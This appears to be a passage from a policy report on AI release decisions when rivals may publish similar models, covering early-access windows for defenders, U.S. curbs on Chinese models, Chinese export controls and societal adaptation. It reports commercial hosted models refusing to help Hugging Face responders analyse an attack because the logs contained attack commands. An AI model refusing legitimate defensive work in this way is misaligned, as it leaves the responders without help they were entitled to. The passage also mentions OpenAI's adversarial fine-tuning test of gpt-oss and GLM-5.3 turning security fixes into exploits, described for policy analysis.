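If attackers are fast, tripling the window from four months to a year raises the chance of success from 38% to only 45%, while doubling the speed of repair raises it to 58%. Money for engineers may therefore protect more people than extra months of secrecy. Commey recommends tying the window to results, such as tested repairs and the number of systems protected, rather than to a date.

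The formula describes one typical defender and leaves out those who never receive access. A developer can give early access to 50 large companies more easily than to thousands of small hospitals, and a finished software patch protects nobody until customers install it. Nobody has measured the rates for a real model. Commey warns that the lag between two models' release dates differs from the time an attacker needs to find a substitute, so the lower rows are only a rough guide.

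Controlled access can also prevent defenders from using a model when they urgently need it. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines. One case can't show how often this happens, but it supports Commey's proposal that hosting companies create an emergency procedure for responders whose identity they have checked in advance.

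### Limiting the use of a rival's model

The American government has considered several ways to discourage people from using Chinese open-weight models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays a report that the Commerce Department had examined putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect stop Americans from using their technology without a licence. Officials were also discussing limits on government purchases and security warnings. Lawfare describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations wrote to oppose broad restrictions.

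By November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The government had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. A bill before the House, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reports.

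Such measures could reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, as many supporters want, but they would do much less to prevent misuse. Airbnb, which uses an Alibaba model for customer service, would obey a ban, but ransomware gangs would ignore it. A ban without exceptions would also have prevented Hugging Face's investigators from using GLM-5.2. Restrictions on hosting are more useful against attackers who lack their own hardware, but they can rent it in another country.

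Governments have more influence before a rival trains its next model. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports a 16 November rule that tightens control over chips for foreign data centres. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the rule covers some data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source said the rule could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all its foreign computing power could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

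If the comparable rival in the waiting example arrived after ten months instead of four, the careful developer could reduce its risk to 1.8% before then. But these delays are forecasts by unnamed sources, and Chinese chips may fill part of the gap. The delays also keep honest users of Chinese models from benefiting from better ones.

The rival's own government, unlike foreign governments, can stop its developers from publishing. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on the weights of some of its most advanced models, citing the risk that non-state attackers would use them against critical infrastructure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the thresholds include either two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 exceeds, or a place among the world's top ten. Companies must already register such exports while the government finishes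 the rules, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft is less strict than it sounds. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. It also doesn't restrict ordinary hosted access (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Whether it keeps any dangerous weights private will depend on how often officials refuse a licence. Still, the draft weakens the claim that Chinese models will always become public whatever anyone else does.

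### Whether rivals' releases lowered standards

DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Within weeks Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. DeepSeek's success probably influenced that decision. But before the release, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to misbehave, to see how dangerous malicious users could make it. So DeepSeek's release seems to have changed the kind of access OpenAI was willing to offer, without making it abandon testing.

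In 2026, caution spread among AI developers as well as haste. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the American government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.ai must already have been building the model, but it may have chosen the date to win over Anthropic's customers. Two months later, according to Axios, it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. This resembles Anthropic's handling of Mythos, but the delay was much shorter.

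OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models in the months after GLM-5.3's release, and American competitors didn't respond to it by publishing hacking models of their own. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman warned that open models of this kind would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models and gains if governments distrust open ones, so his warning is weaker evidence than the delays.

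So far, the public record contains no clear case of a leading developer dropping a safeguard because a rival had released without one. But outsiders would not notice a subtler decline, such as a company testing for three weeks when it would otherwise have tested for five. The clauses about competitors in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies could also lower standards later.

The White House's voluntary review doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Tech Policy Press published an argument that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this doesn't justify exempting them from risk review. The argument is persuasive because a review can't change anything after an open model is published.

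### Releasing a competing model

Once a rival's equivalent model is public, a careful developer no longer has to guess whether somebody else will release one. Commey considers a state that already has a substitute, so withholding a model doesn't change what the state can do. Publishing with safeguards is then better if the yearly benefit to defenders and other users, minus the yearly harm from extra misuse, exceeds the one-time irreversible loss multiplied by the discount rate. With his discount rate of 35% and an irreversible loss of 0.38, the net yearly benefit must exceed about 0.13. If defenders gain 0.3 a year, other users gain 0.1, and extra misuse does 0.2 of harm, the net benefit is 0.2 and the developer should publish. If the harm rises to 0.3, the net benefit falls to 0.1 and the developer should not publish.

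If the rival has published its weights, defenders already have that model too, so the developer should count only what its own model would add, much of which may be dangerous. CAISI, the American testing centre now called CAISSI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Publishing one of those closed models in reply would have given attackers a better tool than the one they could already download.

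An article in Just Security makes a different argument for publishing American models. Most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models, and they will turn to Chinese ones if American companies stop offering them. That is a good reason to publish models no more dangerous than those already available. For stronger models, hosted access gives defenders most of the benefit and lets the developer correct a mistake.

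### Defences and the harm that remains

Stronger defences work no matter who released the model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this "adaptation" and expect it to matter more as training gets cheaper. In 2020, the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers can train such models, so a policy that relies on restraining developers has to restrain more of them every year.

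"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. For an attack on a water system, avoidance means making the attempt harder or riskier, for example through agreements to prosecute attackers across borders. Defence means stopping an attempt from succeeding, perhaps by repairing the operator's software beforehand. Remedy means limiting the damage after an attack succeeds, through spare pumps, quick repairs and compensation.

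In the Larch case, a foreign developer published its model when 24 of the 40 flaws in the water pumps were still open. At four repairs a week, the pump makers would need six more weeks. Counting the flaws open at the start of each week gives a total of 84 weeks of exposure. If the government paid for enough engineers to triple the rate, the repairs would take two weeks and the total would fall to 36. Operators could also disconnect the worst-affected pumps from the internet that afternoon.

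Security fixes also create a risk, because they show attackers where the vulnerability was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Open-source developers often publish a fix some time before it reaches users, and they now have a strong reason to shorten that delay.

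Efforts at defence are still modest. Senators have proposed about $2.68 billion for the federal agency that helps protect hospitals, water systems and local governments from hacking, about 3% more than the year before, according to MeriTalk. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that shares reports of software flaws found with AI, but the announcement didn't include the number of flaws repaired.

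Spending on recovery helps most where the harm can be repaired. Suppose an attack on a water company's billing system does 100 units of damage, and good backups recover 80 of them. Halving the chance of such an attack then saves only another 10 units per attack otherwise expected. If the attack poisons people instead and also does 100 units of damage, backups recover nothing, and halving the chance saves 50.

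Whether a harm can be undone is a separate question from whether anyone can recall the model. Shutting down a hosted model will not undo a death it helped someone cause, while a filter can remove spam produced by an open model that nobody can recall. Copied medical records and a virus that has begun to spread cannot be called back either. For irreversible harms like these, avoidance and defence have to be ready before the rival's model arrives, and the four to seven months that open models lag behind may be all the time there is to prepare them.
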